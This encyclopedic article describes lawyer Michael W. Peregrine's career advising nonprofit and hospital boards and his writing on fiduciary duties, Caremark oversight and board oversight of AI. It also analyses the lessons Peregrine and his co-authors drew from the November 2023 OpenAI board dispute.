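# Michael W. Peregrine: legal career and views on how boards should govern AI

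## Legal career and the duties of boards

Michael W. Peregrine is an American lawyer who advises boards of directors on corporate governance, the rules and practices that determine who in an organization makes decisions and who is accountable for them. Most of his work concerns nonprofits, especially hospitals and health systems. He spent more than twenty years as a partner at the law firm McDermott Will & Emery in Chicago and is now a Fellow at the consultancy SullivanCotter. Since 2022 he has also written about how boards should oversee artificial intelligence (AI), including a co-written article on the 2023 dispute at OpenAI. He applies to AI the same rules about directors' duties that he had been explaining to hospital boards since the early 2000s.

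### Education and posts

Peregrine earned a BA at Texas Christian University in 1977 and a law degree at Northwestern University in 1980, according to McDermott. Illinois licensed him to practice the same year, according to Super Lawyers' *Michael W. Peregrine*. He was a partner at another Chicago firm, Gardner, Carton & Douglas, when he published *Legal Issues in Mergers and Acquisitions* in spring 2001. He had moved to McDermott by July 1, 2004, when a drafting group that included him released a paper for hospital boards that listed him with the firm (Conard, Hastings and colleagues, 2004).

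McDermott Will & Emery merged with Schulte Roth & Zabel on August 1, 2025, to form McDermott Will & Schulte, a firm of more than 1,750 lawyers (McDermott Will & Schulte, 2025). Peregrine stayed through the merger, and the American Health Law Association (AHLA) introduced him as a partner of the renamed firm in a podcast episode, AHLA's *Health Care Corporate Governance*. He has since moved to SullivanCotter, where he advises the firm's governance practice and works with nonprofit boards and senior executives. SullivanCotter's *Michael Peregrine* gives no starting date, but the podcast indicates that he left the law firm after August 2025.

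### The practice

At McDermott he worked as outside governance counsel, advising the boards of organizations that hired the firm. McDermott describes his clients as hospitals and health systems, universities, disease charities, social service agencies, health insurers, drug companies and financial institutions, but does not name them. Boards brought him in for confidential reviews of their own conduct, investigations, disciplinary matters, disputes among directors, and problems with regulators or the press. Because so much of this work is confidential, his publications are the best public evidence of what he tells clients.

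His specialty was governance after mergers. By 2021 he had advised on more than 125 transactions in which an organization changed control, according to the biography in his monograph, *Conflicts of Interest and the Non-Profit Board* (2021). A nonprofit hospital has no shares to sell, so control usually passes through the power to appoint and remove directors, and the new board can inherit a good deal of resentment.

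In his 2001 article, Peregrine described one such failure. A Catholic hospital and a community hospital in Manchester, New Hampshire, merged in 1994 to form Optima Healthcare. Four years later, the state attorney general challenged the deal. He found that the merger had changed the hospitals' charitable missions, in part by ending acute care at the Catholic hospital, and that the parties should have sought court approval first. He also faulted them for leaving the community out of the decision. The merger ended in June 2000. Peregrine advised other boards to expect this kind of scrutiny from the start and to consider including terms for undoing the merger in every merger agreement.

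Most descriptions of Peregrine's standing have one origin. McDermott called him "one of the leading national corporate governance counselors." The same sentence appears in *Michael Peregrine*, a profile from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body that publishes guidance for boards. It is also in the legal directory Chambers' profile, *Michael W Peregrine* (2023), which marks the text as supplied by Peregrine himself.

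Chambers itself ranked him in Band 1, its top tier, for healthcare law. McDermott reports the same rank for every year from 2005 to 2023 and the title of "Senior Statesperson" in 2024. Best Lawyers has recognized him since 1993, and its 2026 edition does so for health care law, listing corporate governance only as an additional area of practice. These directories record a reputation in health care law. The closest thing to an outside judgment of his governance work is his appointment in 2024 as a fellow of the American College of Governance Counsel.

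He has also written for a general business audience. He is a Senior Contributor to Forbes, where he covers governance, leadership and boardroom culture, and he has contributed to the *New York Times* feature DealBook and to law-school blogs at Harvard and Columbia. In April 2017, when revision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was under discussion, he urged lawmakers to be cautious. Congress had passed the act in response to the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and Peregrine called it "the keystone of modern corporate governance," according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Happy Birthday Sarbanes-Oxley*. Outside law, he wrote *How Chicago Played a Major Role in the 1960 Presidential Race* (2024) for the *Chicago Tribune*.

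### What directors owe

An organization's executives manage it from day to day, while its board of directors appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the rest. Directors usually have other jobs and meet a few times a year. Much of governance law concerns how closely they must oversee the organization.

Peregrine's most official writing on board duties is a set of three white papers that the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services, the department's anti-fraud watchdog, published jointly with the AHLA. McDermott credits him as a co-author of all three. The first appeared in April 2003, and Paul Hastings' *OIG Releases Corporate Compliance Resource* (2003) noted that the office had never before given health care boards specific guidance. The papers are not binding, and HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Responsibility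 and Health Care Quality* (2007) carries a notice that the guidance lacks the force of law.

*Corporate Responsibility and Health Care Quality* (Callender, Hastings and colleagues, 2007), the last of the set, which Peregrine wrote with four others, divides a board's work into making decisions and exercising oversight. A hospital board makes a decision when it grants a surgeon the right to operate there, and exercises oversight by keeping "a finger on the pulse" of the institution all year. Executives are expected to brief the board on new developments and legal risks. Directors should ask whether controls exist to catch those risks, and inquire further when something worries them or ought to.

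Fiduciary duty, a director's or officer's legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organization, underlies both kinds of work. Callender and colleagues write that the duty of care requires directors to act in good faith, with the care an ordinarily prudent person would use in similar circumstances, and in a way they reasonably believe to be best for the corporation. The duty does not require perfection or complete knowledge of a subject, and directors may rely on executives and outside advisers where justified. Courts also protect directors through the business judgment rule, under which a judge will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if the director had no personal stake in it, was reasonably informed and rationally believed it was right.

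The 2007 paper turned this into questions for a hospital board to ask management, including how staff report medical errors, who protects them when they do, and which concerns go to the board. It recommended a small number of vital indicators, because a board given too many figures may miss the ones that matter. It also argued that a hospital board needs members who understand patient safety, for the same reason that it puts financial experts on its audit committee. The financial stakes could be large. One California hospital had recently paid $59.5 million to settle allegations that it failed to supervise cardiologists who performed unnecessary invasive procedures.

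Peregrine's monograph for the Governance Institute, a membership organization for nonprofit hospital boards, covers the duty of loyalty. The institute later condensed it into a short guide, *Conflict of Interest* (2021). The duty requires directors to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own and those of any group that chose them. Older courts treated nonprofit directors much like trustees and generally forbade them to do business with the organization. Peregrine explained that modern law allows such dealings if the director discloses them and the board reviews them properly.

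If a director owns a construction company that is bidding to build a new hospital wing, she has to tell the board, which then decides whether a conflict exists and whether it can manage it. Peregrine's test is whether her interest is significant enough that one could reasonably expect it to influence her vote. If the deal goes through without adequate review, a court may cancel it, and she has to show that its terms were fair. Peregrine accepted that "conflicts happen" but insisted that directors disclose them. He warned that courts are more likely to impose financial penalties for disloyalty than for carelessness.

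Directors of a nonprofit also have a duty of obedience, which requires them to further the charitable purpose written into the organization's founding documents. Some states treat it as part of the duty of loyalty. Because of this duty, a charity may be wrong to accept the highest price for its assets, though that price is often reason enough for a business corporation to sell. In 2001, Peregrine regarded a 1999 New York decision about the Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital as the leading statement of the duty. The trustees had agreed to sell the hospital to a real estate developer, which made the most attractive financial offer, and planned to spend the proceeds on clinics. The attorney general objected and won. The court found that the offer had prompted the trustees to change the hospital's purpose, a decision they should have considered carefully before agreeing to any sale. It criticized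 them for giving too little thought to lower bids from other nonprofit hospitals that would have continued the hospital's mission. It also noted that their investment bankers would earn a fee only if a sale succeeded.

### Oversight: Caremark and the McDonald's rulings

The duty of care works well enough when a board has voted on a decision that can be examined, but it is harder to apply when the board failed to act because it was uninformed. In that situation, US lawyers turn to the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 Delaware case about a health care company. Delaware cases matter because many large American companies are incorporated there.

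The duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risk to the board, and to respond to its warnings. According to Pierluigi Matera's 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it, typically by ignoring a red flag (a warning sign of serious risk).

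In either case the person suing has to show bad faith, which makes Caremark claims very hard to win. Slowness, poor judgment and even a disastrous result are not enough. The failure must be sustained or systematic, or the directors must have known of a red flag and disregarded it. Matera therefore places the doctrine under the duty of loyalty, whereas Callender and colleagues, citing the original Caremark decision, had presented board oversight as part of the duty of care. The distinction matters when reading Peregrine's advice, because directors can fall far short of the care expected of them without facing Caremark liability, which begins only when they have more or less abandoned the job.

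Courts look more closely at how a board oversees risks central to the organization's work, which lawyers now call mission-critical risks, and expect the board itself to monitor them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which arose from a listeria outbreak at an ice cream maker, the Delaware Supreme Court expected the board to have its own way of monitoring food safety. A later case against Boeing's directors applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety.

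Patient safety is a clear example of a mission-critical risk for a hospital. Suppose nurses file thirty reports in a year about an infusion pump that delivers the wrong dose, and a patient dies. If the hospital never created a way for such reports to reach the board, the directors could be held liable for failing to monitor the risk. They could also be held liable if they received the reports and failed to follow up. But if a sound reporting system existed and the chief nursing officer withheld the reports, the directors would probably escape liability because, as Matera points out, a board cannot consciously disregard a warning it never received.

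The law on the oversight duties of officers, such as the chief nursing officer, changed in 2023. McDonald's shareholders had sued the company's former global head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. In January the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim proceed, holding that officers owe oversight duties as directors do. An officer's duty generally covers his or her own area, so a head of human resources has to gather information about the workforce and report red flags to superiors, while a chief executive is responsible for the whole company. Shareholders still had to show bad faith. In March the court dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had acted once they knew of the problem. Under this reasoning, an officer who deliberately suppressed the nurses' reports could face a claim even though the board did not.

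Peregrine followed the case closely, and McDermott's *Peregrine Publications* includes client memos on it from February, March and May 2023. The Delaware decisions did not automatically apply to his hospital clients, though. Many nonprofits incorporate in other states, and a nonprofit has no shareholders to bring this kind of suit, so the state attorney general is more likely to sue. For these hospitals, Caremark serves chiefly as a model of responsible oversight, which is how the 2007 white paper used it.

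### The general counsel as counselor

An organization's general counsel, its most senior in-house lawyer, is among the officers best placed to see a red flag early and report it to the board. Peregrine has argued in several columns that boards underuse this person. In *Two Governance Studies Confirm Expanded Role for General Counsel* he wrote that the role had grown beyond that of "technical advisor" to include "wise counselor and management business partner." Besides telling the board whether a proposed contract is legal, a counselor might say that the contract is unwise or that the directors have not discussed what should worry them.

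General counsel commonly attend board meetings, answer questions there and sometimes meet the directors without other executives present. Peregrine also wanted more formal occasions, such as a quarterly report in which the lawyer could raise any issue that matters, or should matter, to the board. In *The General Counsel's New Opening to the Governance Committee*, he suggested that counsel take new commentaries on governance to the relevant board committee and use them to start a discussion.

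A lawyer who acts as a "management business partner" helps executives carry out their plans, which makes it awkward to warn the board about those same plans. The inspector general's office had raised a related concern in 1998, when it saw some risk in putting a hospital's compliance staff, who check that the hospital obeys the law, under its general counsel. In 2003, however, an American Bar Association task force recommended that the general counsel take primary responsibility for legal compliance. Conard and colleagues, including Peregrine, described both positions in 2004 and prescribed no single structure, but they insisted that whoever runs the compliance program from day to day must have direct access to the board.

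Peregrine gave a similar answer for the general counsel, writing that the general counsel "also reports to the board" and that the board has to oversee the general counsel's office as it oversees other functions. This is reasonable in principle, but it depends on directors protecting a lawyer who brings them news the chief executive doesn't want them to hear.

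## Advice to boards on overseeing AI, 2022 to 2024

On April 21, 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Peregrine wrote a short memo on AI for the governance, compliance and information technology committees of health system boards. *The Wall Street Journal* had just run a series of articles on how organizations use AI and how governments might regulate it. Peregrine (2022) drew five themes from the series and told directors that they needed to be generally aware of them to oversee AI or make informed decisions about it.

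The first theme was that health care organizations were rapidly adopting AI to give clinicians timely information from vast amounts of data. The second was that organizations had to recognize when AI was not working as intended, and to start with problems it could solve rather than with the available tools. The other three concerned regulation. Government rules might have to replace voluntary guidance and self-regulation, lawmakers wanted to protect consumers without holding back innovation, and early rules focused on fairness, transparency, safety and cybersecurity, privacy, and sustainability.

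Peregrine also warned that an AI failure could become a mission-critical risk that the board itself should monitor under the Caremark doctrine. He did not say which failures would qualify. A failure in software that reads scans clearly could, because it affects patient safety, but one in software that drafts billing letters probably would not. A board that treated every AI product as mission-critical would soon receive too many reports to review.

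Peregrine wanted two executives, the general counsel and the chief compliance officer, to do most of the work. The general counsel would find ways to support the board's oversight and help it decide whether to recruit people with AI experience. Together, the two would consider how to prepare the compliance program for likely regulation. He suggested that boards decide which committee would oversee AI before a commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was due to report on the subject that fall. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) did not release the report until March 9 of the following year.

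The memo was less detailed than advice Peregrine had already published. In *Fiduciary Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2021), he and Bernadette Broccolo, a fellow McDermott partner, had explained to health care boards why AI needs closer attention than most technology. AI systems can change after a hospital installs them, so someone has to keep checking that they are still safe and effective. Broccolo and Peregrine urged directors to resist the temptation to leave the subject largely to management.

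Broccolo and Peregrine also advised boards to scale their criteria for scrutinizing products the way the Food and Drug Administration had proposed to scale its own. Under that proposal, software that applies fixed rules to a narrow problem would get lighter oversight, and autonomous software whose reasoning a clinician cannot follow would get stricter review. The two thought a standing board committee might be critical. It would have expert members, use executives responsible for AI as its staff, and report regularly to the full board.

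### Hospital boards and Altman's testimony

Five days after the memo, on April 26, 2022, Peregrine published *The Looming Board Challenge*, a Forbes column for a general business audience. According to McDermott's summary, it discussed AI's growth into a critical part of every company's strategy. Three more Forbes columns probably date from 2023. *AI's Regulatory Framework Begins To Take Shape* discussed the Chamber's report, so it appeared on or after March 9. *AI Regulatory Efforts Creep Forward While Board Oversight Lags* covered companies' first rules on employees' use of AI and probably appeared that spring. *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Sends A Message To Corporate Leaders* covered what government regulation would mean for directors and probably appeared around the middle of the year. McDermott describes each column in a single line, which gives its topic but not its argument.

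Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified about AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. The following week, Peregrine and David Jarrard, founder of a health care communications firm, published an article for hospital boards in Becker's Hospital Review. They quoted Altman's fear that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and his warning that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

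Peregrine and Jarrard called Altman's support for regulation "quite the admission." Fortune (2023) found it unsurprising, because technology companies expected regulation and were trying to shape it to their advantage. Peregrine and Jarrard also used Altman's quotations to argue that patients are right to be anxious about AI in their care. The quotations are weak evidence for this, because Altman was talking about what a whole industry might do to the world, not about the risks of particular hospital tools, such as how often a radiology tool will miss a tumor.

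The article's practical advice does not depend on Altman. Peregrine and Jarrard offered boards five steps, of which three were things to do:

- create a board committee on science, technology and innovation, with broad oversight of AI;
- set up an AI ethics panel among the managers, to see that the organization applies proper safeguards;
- give the general counsel and the chief compliance officer wider duties for evaluating AI investments and preparing for regulation.

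The remaining steps for directors were to avoid complacency and not to wait for a perfect plan. The two men allowed that AI might turn out like cryptocurrency, "a passing storm with lots of thunder but little rain," but thought this unlikely because large corporations were investing so much in it. They reminded directors that the business judgment rule protects informed risk-taking.

### Keeping the board's role separate from management's

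Peregrine gave his fullest advice of 2023 in *The Argument for Strong Board Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, an article written with Alya Sulaiman, another McDermott partner, and published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog on July 28, 2023. They conceded that no statute or court required boards to adopt particular procedures for AI, and that boards should not formally oversee every technology a company uses because the bureaucracy would be unsupportable. They argued that AI deserved an exception because it combines unusual promise, complexity and risk, and they gave risk the most weight.

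They cited the view that AI might threaten humanity's existence and thought it irresponsible for a board to ignore that view, but did not explain what a hospital or a retailer should do about it. Their examples from press reports were more relevant to directors, who can ask whether their own organizations use anything similar. In those reports, hiring algorithms had shown bias, a mental health chatbot had given patients bad advice, and insurers had routinely denied care on the basis of an algorithm.

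Peregrine and Sulaiman expected resistance from technology leaders, researchers and developers who believed that corporate monitoring would slow innovation. They also objected to the term "AI governance," which companies were using for management's internal policies and standards on AI. They approved of such policies but insisted that the policies could not replace board oversight. In their scheme, management develops the AI strategy, buys and runs the systems, and handles legal compliance. The board approves the strategy, sets basic policy, decides on major acquisitions and monitors risk.

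Peregrine and Sulaiman then advised boards to work with management to define how much risk the organization will accept from each use of AI, and to recruit someone with AI expertise, either as a director or as an outside member of a committee. Monitoring could fall to the full board, a standing committee, a subcommittee or a purely advisory committee, depending on how heavily the company uses technology and AI, the board's size and its members' knowledge of AI. Directors would need education, and officers and the board would need regular information about AI risks. For examples of reporting systems, they referred readers to recent Delaware decisions under Caremark but didn't name any.

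They also wrote that no leading business, leadership or policy organization had issued specific guidance on the board's approach to AI. This contradicts a 2021 article in which Broccolo and Peregrine recommended a World Economic Forum guide with four steps for assigning responsibility for AI among the board, its committees and management. Peregrine's advice in a 2023 webinar was more consistent with the 2021 article. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Key Takeaways* (2023), he and his partner Jennifer Geetter urged boards and general counsel to use emerging guidance to design their own frameworks.

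### The NACD report of October 2024

On October 7, 2024, NACD published *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, a report by a 24-member commission whose members served on more than 50 boards, according to NACD (2024). Peregrine welcomed the report that week in a guest post on The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability. He said it was the first time a prominent board development organization had formally recognized corporate governance's role in the use of technology.

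NACD's *AI and Board Governance* (2023) had outlined the board's role in AI more than a year before the 2024 report, and another NACD guide included an AI oversight checklist for boards. Broccolo and Peregrine had cited a 2019 NACD report that urged directors to engage with AI. The 2024 report covered technology and data in general, not only AI. It listed generative AI, clean energy, semiconductors and space among the technologies worth watching.

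The commission grouped its ten recommendations under oversight, insight and foresight, and its co-chairs explained them in a summary for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. In *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, Kenny and Denzel describe oversight as revising the board's structures and procedures. They describe insight as understanding the technologies and management's plans for them, and foresight as testing the assumptions behind those plans and making time to discuss the future.

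On oversight, the commission wanted every standing committee to take regular responsibility for technology that affects its work, and the full board to keep responsibility for overall strategy. A separate technology committee was optional, and most useful during a major disruption or digital transformation. At a hospital, the quality committee might examine diagnostic software while the audit committee reviewed the use of patient data. The governance committee would rewrite the committees' charters so that no responsibility was left unassigned.

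The commission also asked boards to reconsider which decisions they review. Many boards review only projects above a certain cost, and a pilot of new technology often costs far less. Kenny and Denzel suggest adding other triggers, such as the effect on customers or their trust. A hospital that tested a free diagnostic tool on patients would then have to tell its board.

The recommendations on insight concern reporting and education. More than a third of directors in one survey said they received inadequate measures of technology's effect on performance. The commission proposed reports on progress against deadlines, costs, the condition of older systems and data quality, and it wanted management to identify who is responsible for each technology. It also recommended that boards agree on what directors need to know, train them alongside executives, and include technology proficiency in their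 evaluations. One board represented on the commission held optional webinars on new technology every two months.

The commission was wary of relying on a single expert because other directors may defer to that person on matters they all have a duty to oversee. Dunshee (2024), in *Technology Governance*, made a similar point, though she noted that technology and telecommunications was the most common background among new directors of S&P 500 companies that year. This concern complicates Peregrine and Sulaiman's advice to recruit someone with AI expertise. An expert can help the other directors ask better questions, but they still have to understand the answers. Peregrine did not discuss the risk of deference in his post.

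To improve foresight, the commission mostly advised boards to change how they used meeting time. It found board agendas crowded with reports on the past and recommended open-ended discussions of new technology more than once a year. One board color-coded its agenda to see how much of each meeting it spent on the past.

Peregrine listed all ten recommendations but regrouped them. He called five "board-related," namely the four on oversight and the one on evaluating directors' proficiency. He called the rest, including better metrics and everything under foresight, "additional." The grouping suggests that he cared most about structure and authority. He repeated his warnings about internal resistance and the term "AI governance," and proposed that the governance and technology committees review the report together and bring a plan to the full board. On October 11, Peregrine (2024) recommended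 the report to health care boards in *Health Industry Boards Primed for Closer Technology Oversight*.

His summary left out the most usable parts of the report, which are its sample division of work among committees, its criteria for delegating decisions and its suggested metrics. Morrison (2024), in *Board Technology Oversight*, directed readers to all three in only a short notice.

### Whether a board could act on the advice

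Peregrine's position changed little between 2022 and 2024. He wanted the board to oversee AI while management ran it, the general counsel to help, and directors to start before regulators forced them to. His reasons and his choice of helpers changed more. In 2022 he relied on newspaper coverage and the prospect of regulation. By July 2023 he put risk first and was defending the board's role against people inside the company, and in 2024 he could point to a standard written by directors. The memo and the Becker's article gave the compliance officer a prominent role, which the 2024 post gave to the chief technology officer instead.

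A board could use this advice to assign AI oversight to a committee, change its approval rules, schedule training and ask management for a regular report. Many boards have not gone that far. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites a 2025 NACD finding that only 27 percent of boards had formally added AI governance to their committee charters, and a 2026 survey in which 26 percent discussed AI at every meeting.

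The advice includes much less detail on what should happen once the reports arrive. If a hospital used software to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, its directors would need to know how many cases the software misses, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it works worse for some patients than for others. The NACD metrics deal mainly with budgets, deadlines and systems. Broccolo and Peregrine came closer in 2021 by calling for monitoring of real-world performance, but they did not say what to measure. Peregrine never suggested how bad the results would have to be before management must alert the board or stop using the software.

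Some of this vagueness is reasonable, since a threshold that suits a sepsis alert would make no sense for a scheduling tool. But the hospital white paper he co-wrote in 2007 at least gave directors questions to ask about medical errors, and he could have done the same for AI. The gap also matters under Caremark, because directors who have never discussed what counts as a red flag in an AI report may not recognize one.

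## The OpenAI board dispute and its eight lessons

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days he had his job back. Two months later Peregrine and two co-authors used the dispute to explain what the law expects of boards in general. The dispute suited his expertise because the board that fired Altman governed a nonprofit, as did the hospital boards he had advised for decades.

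### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a 501(c)(3), a US nonprofit exempt from income tax because it operates for charitable or similar purposes. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for the computing power this required, so in 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled and which limited what investors and employees could earn. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. As Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, directors had to put the mission ahead of investors' profits, and Microsoft, which committed more than $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

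The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday, November 17, the board met without Brockman and dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. Brockman lost his position as chairman and quit the same day.

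By Monday nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Sutskever signed too, although he had reportedly helped to remove Altman. By November 22 Altman was chief executive again, under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.

### The board's power over the chief executive

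Peregrine wrote *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* with Robert Louthian, a McDermott colleague, and Charles Elson, a retired University of Delaware professor who founded the university's center for corporate governance. The article appeared on the CLS Blue Sky Blog on January 26, 2024. Most of its eight lessons take a single paragraph.

Peregrine, Louthian and Elson begin with board authority. The law makes the board responsible for the business, and the chief executive acts as its delegate. The board can take back any authority it gives him, and he has no other. They write that corporate law generally does not recognize an all-powerful chief executive whom the board merely advises. Altman had raised billions of dollars and had the loyalty of nearly the whole staff, but neither fact gave him a legal right to stay. OpenAI's charitable status did not weaken the board's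 position either, because Delaware's corporation statute applies to nonprofits in largely the same way as to businesses, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) points out.

Another lesson, which follows from this, is that the board has to monitor the chief executive's performance however valuable he is, and that serious doubts about his candor could be grounds for dismissal. The article does not explain why candor matters so much, but the reason is that outside directors learn most of what they know about a company from its executives, and the law protects directors who rely on those reports in good faith. Directors who no longer believe the chief executive lose much of that protection and can no longer oversee anything else.

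The article pointed to the forthcoming results of an outside review that the new board had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion." It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The findings on discretion and removal are consistent with the article, which had said only that a lack of candor could justify dismissal.

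The summary came from a committee of the new board, which at the same time expressed full confidence in Altman and had good reason to want the matter closed. The argument about his candor continued. In sworn testimony at a trial in May 2026, former directors criticized his honesty and integrity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

The review gave less support to the article's lesson on risk monitoring. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson called the dispute a vivid reminder that the law probably expects boards to oversee AI risks. Citing the McDonald's ruling on officers' duties, they wanted executives to run an internal system for reporting on AI safety. They also mentioned allegations that the directors had worried deeply about the safety of Altman's strategy, but WilmerHale found that the decision to fire him "did not arise out of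 concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. The firing is therefore a poor example of a board acting on a safety warning, although the advice to build a reporting system does not depend on that example.

The dispute also exposes a gap in that advice. A system that executives run is only as reliable as they are, and the OpenAI board had lost trust in the most senior executive. After the review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A board in this position needs a channel like this so that staff can raise concerns without going through the people they are worried about.

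### Reversing the decision

On clarity of decision-making, the article advises boards to have the courage to reverse a decision if they believe it rested on mistaken impressions or bad data, or if evidence later clears the person concerned. But a board that reverses itself mainly because of outside pressure will "almost always" lose credibility.

This assumes that directors can tell pressure apart from new information. At OpenAI, the staff revolt was both. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the firing to destabilize the company, so the employees' letter showed them that they had badly misjudged its effects. By the article's test, a mistaken impression is a good reason to reconsider. If the directors had held firm and the employees had carried out their threat, the board would have kept control of a company with almost no staff, which probably would not have saved its credibility.

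The board had also damaged its credibility before it reversed its decision to fire Altman. WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Foley & Lardner adds that the board appointed two interim chief executives in quick succession. No one can say how much of the damage came from the firing rather than the reversal.

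The lesson is more convincing as a warning about the board as an institution. Fan and Nguyen argue that the reversal showed business and financial pressure could override safety concerns, and that this would make later safeguards harder to impose. Only D'Angelo kept his seat, but his new colleagues took over a board that had already failed once to enforce its authority over Altman.

The article doesn't explain how to dismiss a chief executive competently. Foley & Lardner advises directors to work out beforehand how employees and investors will react, to prepare a communication plan, and to consult outside lawyers, bankers and public relations advisers. Peregrine had spent years guiding boards through crises, so one would expect similar advice from him. At the 2026 trial, witnesses accused OpenAI's old board of following bad legal advice. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros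 Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

### Why the employees revolted

The article's lesson on workforce culture is that the revolt could embolden employees elsewhere to defy unpopular board decisions. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson compare the revolt to "informal unionization without the actual union." The comparison describes the employees' method well enough, since they threatened to quit together, but it does not explain why nearly all of them wanted to.

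Foley & Lardner finds it understandable, for financial reasons, that employees opposed Altman's firing. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. They would have bought shares from employees who otherwise had little chance to sell them. The firing derailed the deal, but Altman's return revived it.

Money probably explains the revolt better than the union comparison does. OpenAI's employees were defending their chief executive and the value of their own stakes rather than bargaining over pay and working conditions, so they look more like angry shareholders than a union. But money doesn't explain everything. In their letter, employees accused the directors of incompetence and of undermining the mission, and leaving for Microsoft would have put at risk the value of the shares they hoped to sell. Microsoft's offer mattered because it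 made their threat to leave believable.

If this is right, the lesson applies to fewer organizations than the article suggests. Nurses at a nonprofit hospital may be furious when the board fires a popular chief executive, but they own no shares in the hospital and cannot all move to a single rival the following week. The boards most at risk are at companies whose employees hold valuable shares and have skills that a competitor would pay for immediately.

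### A charity that owns a business

The article's most useful legal reasoning concerns OpenAI's charitable status. A 501(c)(3) organization must operate exclusively for charitable purposes. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson warn that a "capped profit model" does not necessarily meet that requirement, and neither does "effective altruism," a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. They call this lesson the limits of altruism.

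They do not spell out why a cap is insufficient, but a made-up example shows the problem. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a company that caps returns at twenty times the investment. Until she has received $200 million, she has the same interest in higher profits as an investor in any other company. The cap limits her return but does not restrict how the company earns money, so it could sell the same chatbot to the same customers with or without one. Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit, but the company may never earn enough to reach it.

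US charities may own businesses purely as investments. A nonprofit hospital could own a parking company, for example, and spend the income on patients, because the hospital would still be doing its charitable work. According to the article, this is harder when the subsidiary's business was once the charity's only activity. After OpenAI moved its main activity into the subsidiary, the nonprofit's claim to be working for the public depended heavily on how it used its control. The article therefore advises such a board to record formally how each decision about the subsidiary supports the charitable purpose as well as the financial return. If OpenAI's board approved a new model, the minutes should explain how releasing it would serve the mission.

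The article's lesson on mission confusion is that nonprofit directors owe a duty to the mission even when it is as vague as benefiting humanity. They need more discipline in that case, especially when the subsidiary is worth far more than the charity that owns it. The duty is hard to apply because such a mission rules out so little. The trustees of the Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital lost in court because they tried to give up a specific purpose, running a hospital. An OpenAI director, however, could say that either releasing a powerful model early or delaying it benefits humanity. Only the reasoning the board recorded at the time can show whether it based its decision on the mission.

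Foley & Lardner doubts that the law lets directors serve humanity and ignore the subsidiary's investors and employees. It cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision that applies standards from business cases to nonprofit directors. But a shared standard of care and loyalty does not make a charity's investors its beneficiaries, and OpenAI had told these investors that the mission came before profit. The firm also suggests, with some irony, that Altman's quick return showed that the board should have given more weight to the money he brought in, but his return showed only who had more power and does not settle what the directors' duty was.

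Peregrine and his co-authors have the better argument here, and OpenAI's later agreement with California's attorney general supports them. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the public beneficiaries. That list does not include investors or employees.

### Could destroying the company serve the mission?

According to the employees' letter, the board had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. The article quotes a similar phrase from *The New York Times* and treats the issue as an open question that deserves more legal discussion, but does not try to answer it.

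In principle, a board whose duty was to benefit humanity could hardly be obliged to keep a company going if that company were building something that endangered humanity. The directors would still have to act with care. They would need good evidence of the danger and would have to consider milder remedies, such as delaying a product or replacing an executive, before giving up most of the charity's assets.

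The facts of November 2023 give little support to the idea that OpenAI's collapse would have served its mission. WilmerHale found that safety concerns had not caused the firing, and most of the staff were preparing to join Microsoft. Had OpenAI collapsed, much of its expertise would probably have moved to Microsoft, which the nonprofit board did not control. The nonprofit would have lost its main asset for pursuing the mission, and development of the technology would have continued.

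### The structure after 2023

The article's final lesson is to know your structure. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson inferred that several groups at OpenAI had not fully realized how much authority the nonprofit board held, and they advised founders to understand a legal form before choosing it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was unhappy with how the board had used its authority. According to Fortune (2023), he said "Surprises are bad" and wanted changes in governance.

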